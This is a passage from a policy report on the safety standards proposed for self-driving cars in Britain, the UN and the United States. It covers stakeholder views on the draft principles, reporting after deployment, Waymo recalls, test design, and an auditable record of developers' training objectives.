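Groups that have since published their views on the draft include techUK, which represents technology companies; CIHT, the professional body for people who plan and run roads and transport; and ITS UK, the transport technology body that published *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). Clinch and Chamberlayne describe the response of their law firm, Stewarts. Injury lawyers, in APIL's *Automated vehicles* (2025), and the motorcycle industry, in MCIA's *Autonomous Vehicles*, gave their views before there was a draft.

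| Group | Wording or choice at issue | What the group wanted |
|---|---|---|
| CIHT | "Equivalent to" careful and competent drivers | Better than such drivers, with far fewer deaths and serious injuries |
| CIHT | "Interact safely" and "be considerate" (Principle 7) | "Prioritise" vulnerable road users |
| Clinch and Chamberlayne | "Seeking to minimise risk" (Principle 6) | Take active steps to minimise it |
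| Clinch and Chamberlayne | "Being considerate around" (Principle 7) | Stronger wording that also covers micromobility |
| techUK | Behaviours instead of numerical targets | Keep this, add guidance and apply the principles flexibly |
| ITS UK | The draft as a whole | Keep it, with clear definitions, objective metrics and evidence requirements |
| APIL | The choice of standard, before the draft | "Overall, safer than the average human driver", judged mainly by injuries per mile |
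| MCIA | The form of the rules, before the draft | Enforceable technical requirements and continued testing |

CIHT's change to Principle 7 could affect an objective the most. A developer can call a system considerate if its objective includes almost any penalty for passing a cyclist closely. "Prioritise" suggests a ranked rule that puts the cyclist's safety above journey time. The developer could still argue that giving safety a higher weight also prioritises it, so the final text would need to specify whether it requires a ranking or only a higher weight.

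Stewarts' change to Principle 6 is harder to apply literally because a car minimises risk by staying parked. Clinch and Chamberlayne accept that the stronger duty may be too ambitious at first. A workable version would require the developer to show that it had tested safer alternatives and to explain why it rejected them.

The injury lawyers' association, APIL, seems to ask for less than the department, since careful drivers are safer than average ones. Its main concern is proof. It fears that principles will be "open to opinion", whereas anyone can compare injuries per mile with an average. Its preferred standard could be demanding or weak, depending on how much safer than average a car has to be.

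The disagreement over how high to set the standard is mostly about delay. Industry respondents told the department that nobody had defined or could measure a standard higher than "careful and competent", and that a stricter British rule would diverge from international ones. The department accepts this and expects a higher standard to delay the safety benefits. CIHT replies that extra requirements for developers shouldn't deter the government from setting ambitious standards. The department also cites research by DG Cities, which found that a higher standard could significantly increase public support, so a lower one might also slow adoption.

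Cyclists and disabled people have had less influence on the wording. While the Act was a bill, Cycling UK sought amendments to protect cyclists and argued in *Autonomous vehicles* that driverless cars must make roads safer for everyone, not only people in cars. Principle 6 partly addresses this. Disabled Motoring UK (2026) encouraged its members to answer the consultation and called accessibility crucial. Highways News' *Self-driving vehicles* reports that Transport for All, a disabled people's organisation, wants disabled people's experience to shape the technology from the start, though the organisation was commenting on the wider framework.

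CIHT describes needs that the draft could address more directly. Pedestrians can't make eye contact with a driverless car, and many older people have trouble hearing a quiet one. Fear of a collision can keep older and disabled people at home. CIHT wants the regulatory framework to require developers to assess how safe people of different ages, genders and abilities feel, and to design the car's behaviour to minimise intimidation.

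### What the draft leaves to developers

The draft sets no maximum crash rate, and the department gives three main reasons. For some years, British fleets will be too small to test statistically whether they meet a target. A fair benchmark is hard to set because risk varies between roads and some police forces have had trouble recording collisions. Crash figures also arrive too late to help with the first decision to authorise a vehicle.

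These are good reasons not to rely on crash rates at authorisation, but weaker reasons for having no numbers at all. An assessor can measure passing distances and speeds near a school on a test track before anyone is hurt. The driving test and vehicle certification agencies have already written a set of behavioural competencies for automated vehicles, at first for commercial pilot schemes, which could include some of the numbers.

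Developers also keep control over the training objective. None of the ten principles requires them to disclose the reward function, the rating instructions or the indifference point. The department considered a principle on explainability but decided to address the subject elsewhere. Not requiring disclosure leaves companies free to choose a training method and spares regulators from judging code. But an assessor then sees only how the car drives in the situations somebody thought to test, and could miss a reward function that tolerates one crash in 26 trips if the test drives went well.

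Principle 9 requires cars to stay within the limits "under which they are specifically designed to function", and the designer sets those limits. In its response on the wider framework, techUK opposes extra prescriptive rules and wants manufacturers to define, with evidence, the conditions their systems can handle.

Local authorities may want more say. CIHT points out that councils will have to manage many of the consequences and asks for clarity about their role in deployment decisions. Responding to a London Assembly report in October, techUK argued that local consent works best when it follows the national framework. National rules make a car's behaviour easier to predict from one town to the next, but a council is more likely to know which crossing blind pedestrians use.

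After deployment, the dispute is over what companies must report. Most respondents who discussed incident reporting in 2025 wanted companies to report near misses. Without that data, a car that frightens cyclists every day could have a perfect record. Some industry respondents said near-miss measures were neither useful nor practical for judging automated driving, and another respondent observed that human drivers produce no matching data. That gap prevents a comparison with human drivers, but a regulator could still compare two companies, or the same company before and after a software update.

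Liability gives companies another reason to revise their weights. Under a 2018 Act, people injured by a car that is driving itself can claim from its insurer without proving negligence. APIL objects that the injured person must show that the car was driving itself, and that the company's data may be the only evidence. It wants the law to presume that the car was driving itself unless the insurer proves otherwise. Anthony Gold doubts that people can claim this way where a safety driver supervises the car, as in London. Even if they can, a close pass that causes no damage or injury would probably cost the insurer nothing.

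### The United Nations and the United States

A draft United Nations regulation on automated driving uses almost the same standard as Britain, requiring safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". Authorities would apply it during type approval, when they check a vehicle model against technical standards. They would examine both the car and the company, including the company's safety management, test methods, safety case and monitoring of cars in service. In June 2026, the Department for Transport expected the regulation to come into force in early 2027 if adopted.

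Several respondents asked Britain not to add requirements of its own. Others thought the British approach already relied too heavily on manufacturers' safety cases without independent scrutiny, and compared it unfavourably with the regulation of medicines. As Koopman and Widen point out, whoever writes a safety case proposes what counts as acceptable risk. An approval authority can reject the proposal, but it needs enough expertise and data to argue with the company.

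The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American regulator, plans to rely more on tests. Stillman, in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*, reported in July 2026 that the agency wanted to identify "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles, with tests to measure them. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, said that a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". The agency planned to seek comments first and to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends. It had not yet published any thresholds.

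In June the agency also proposed dropping the requirement for manual brake pedals in driverless vehicles, while keeping the same standard for braking performance. Morrison wants to remove or amend other rules that assume a human driver, such as those on mirrors.

American disability organisations also want Congress to act. In a letter, the coalition CCD argues that automated vehicles must detect all types of disabled pedestrians. It also objects that a draft House bill, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, doesn't address disabled passengers' access and safety. Either demand could become a testable competency, such as yielding to someone crossing slowly with a walking frame.

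Morrison has separately told companies to fix the problems that lead their cars to interfere with first responders, pointing out that emergency crews don't bring extra people to drive a robotaxi out of the way. In July, the agency planned to meet developers about this in the following weeks, so it was pressing them before it had a specific rule. Under Britain's draft Principle 8, vehicles should interact safely with emergency services, which includes responding to their instructions. That wording would help when a police officer waves at a car, but it is less clear how it applies to a car that stops across a fire station exit when nobody is there to instruct it.

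### Correcting cars already on the road

Approval tests will miss some faults. In the United States, the recall over rolling stops corrected one after deployment, and Stillman reports two later problems at Waymo. The company recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. It also came under scrutiny because its cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses.

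In the construction-zone case, Waymo changed where its cars could go as well as recalling them. A suspension of this kind protects people while engineers work on the software. For the school buses, Stillman mentions the scrutiny but no remedy. The article also gives no dates for the first incidents or the recall, so it can't show how quickly the system worked. An auditor would need those dates, because the harm depends on them:

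failures before the fix = failures per mile × miles per week × weeks until the fix

A fleet that drives two million miles a week and illegally passes a stopped school bus once every 100,000 miles would make 20 illegal passes a week. If the company takes two weeks to notice the pattern, four to retrain and test the policy, and two to update every car, the fleet would make 160 illegal passes before the fix is complete. If the company keeps its cars away from school bus routes as soon as it notices the pattern, the number falls to 40.

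An annual report, such as the one the British Act requires, would be much too slow for this, because 20 illegal passes a week add up to more than 1,000 in a year. Some respondents in 2025 suggested weekly or monthly data, which would suit a fault shared by every car. The department's summary includes the argument that automated vehicles may vary less than human drivers and so be consistently wrong in certain situations. That uniformity also means one good update can correct the whole fleet.

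An approval test can miss such faults because a car could pass with fresh cones and clean lines and still fail at roadworks on an ordinary British street. CIHT's research found that signs at roadworks are often poor and inconsistent. CIHT also wants a better understanding of how automated vehicles behave where old and new road markings are both visible.

### Precise tests and broad principles

A precise test applies equally to every company, and outsiders can check the result. Small developers also know exactly what to build. But developers can train a learned driving system on the test itself. If a regulator publishes a scene with a cyclist on a straight, dry road and requires 1.5 metres of clearance, a developer could reward the system for meeting that requirement until the car passes every time. The same car might still leave only one metre on a bend, which the test doesn't include.

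A broad principle lets an assessor object to the pass on the bend even though no test covers it. But another assessor might accept the pass, and the developer can't know in advance which assessor it will get. techUK wants the principles applied to "classes of behaviour proportionately and in context". A regulator could then sensibly excuse a car for crossing a line to avoid a child, but it could also excuse routine close passing if a company persuades it that the streets are narrow.

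It would probably be best for the regulator to publish the limits, such as the 1.5 metres a car must leave when it overtakes a cyclist, but keep the test scenes secret from developers until the test. If a car passes 300 scenes drawn at random without a failure, the regulator can be 95% confident that the car fails fewer than 1% of scenes of that kind. The regulator would have to replace the scenes regularly, because developers would learn from each failure.

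Respondents in 2025 pointed out that developers don't test their systems on dummies with diverse appearance or behaviour, so cyclists, wheelchair users, parents and ambulance crews should help choose the scenes in the collection. The regulator should also keep the power to refuse a car that passes every scene but breaks a principle on the road, as long as the regulator publishes its reasons.

### A record for the auditor

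Regulators can test driving without knowing how a company trained its cars, but when a car fails, they need to find out why. The British Act includes powers to require data from companies. A regulator, insurer or city could also make a short record a condition of a contract. The right-hand column shows invented entries for the narrow street:

| Part of the record | What the developer enters | Example |
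|---|---|---|
| Attributes | What the objective measures, what it omits and why | Time, collisions and clearance from cyclists; fear not measured |
| Weights and limits | Every value with its unit, and the indifference point | One point per second saved; eight points lost per 10 cm below 1.5 metres |
| Data sources | Where and when the drives took place, who drove and which habits they had | British towns, 2025; 30% of passes closer than 1.5 metres, removed before training |
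| Raters | How many, how they travel, their instructions and how often they agreed | 40 raters, 15 of them regular cyclists; individual scores kept |
| Groups consulted | Who answered which question, and who was missing | 100 residents compared passes; no wheelchair users, so a further session is due |
| Changes made | Old and new values, date, reason, effect on driving, and requests refused | Clearance penalty raised from one point to eight; car now waits; request for two metres refused, with reasons |

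The last row is the easiest to fake, so the auditor should test it. The developer can set the clearance penalty back to one point, retrain the policy and run it on the same street. If the car still waits behind the cyclist, something other than the consultation changed its behaviour.
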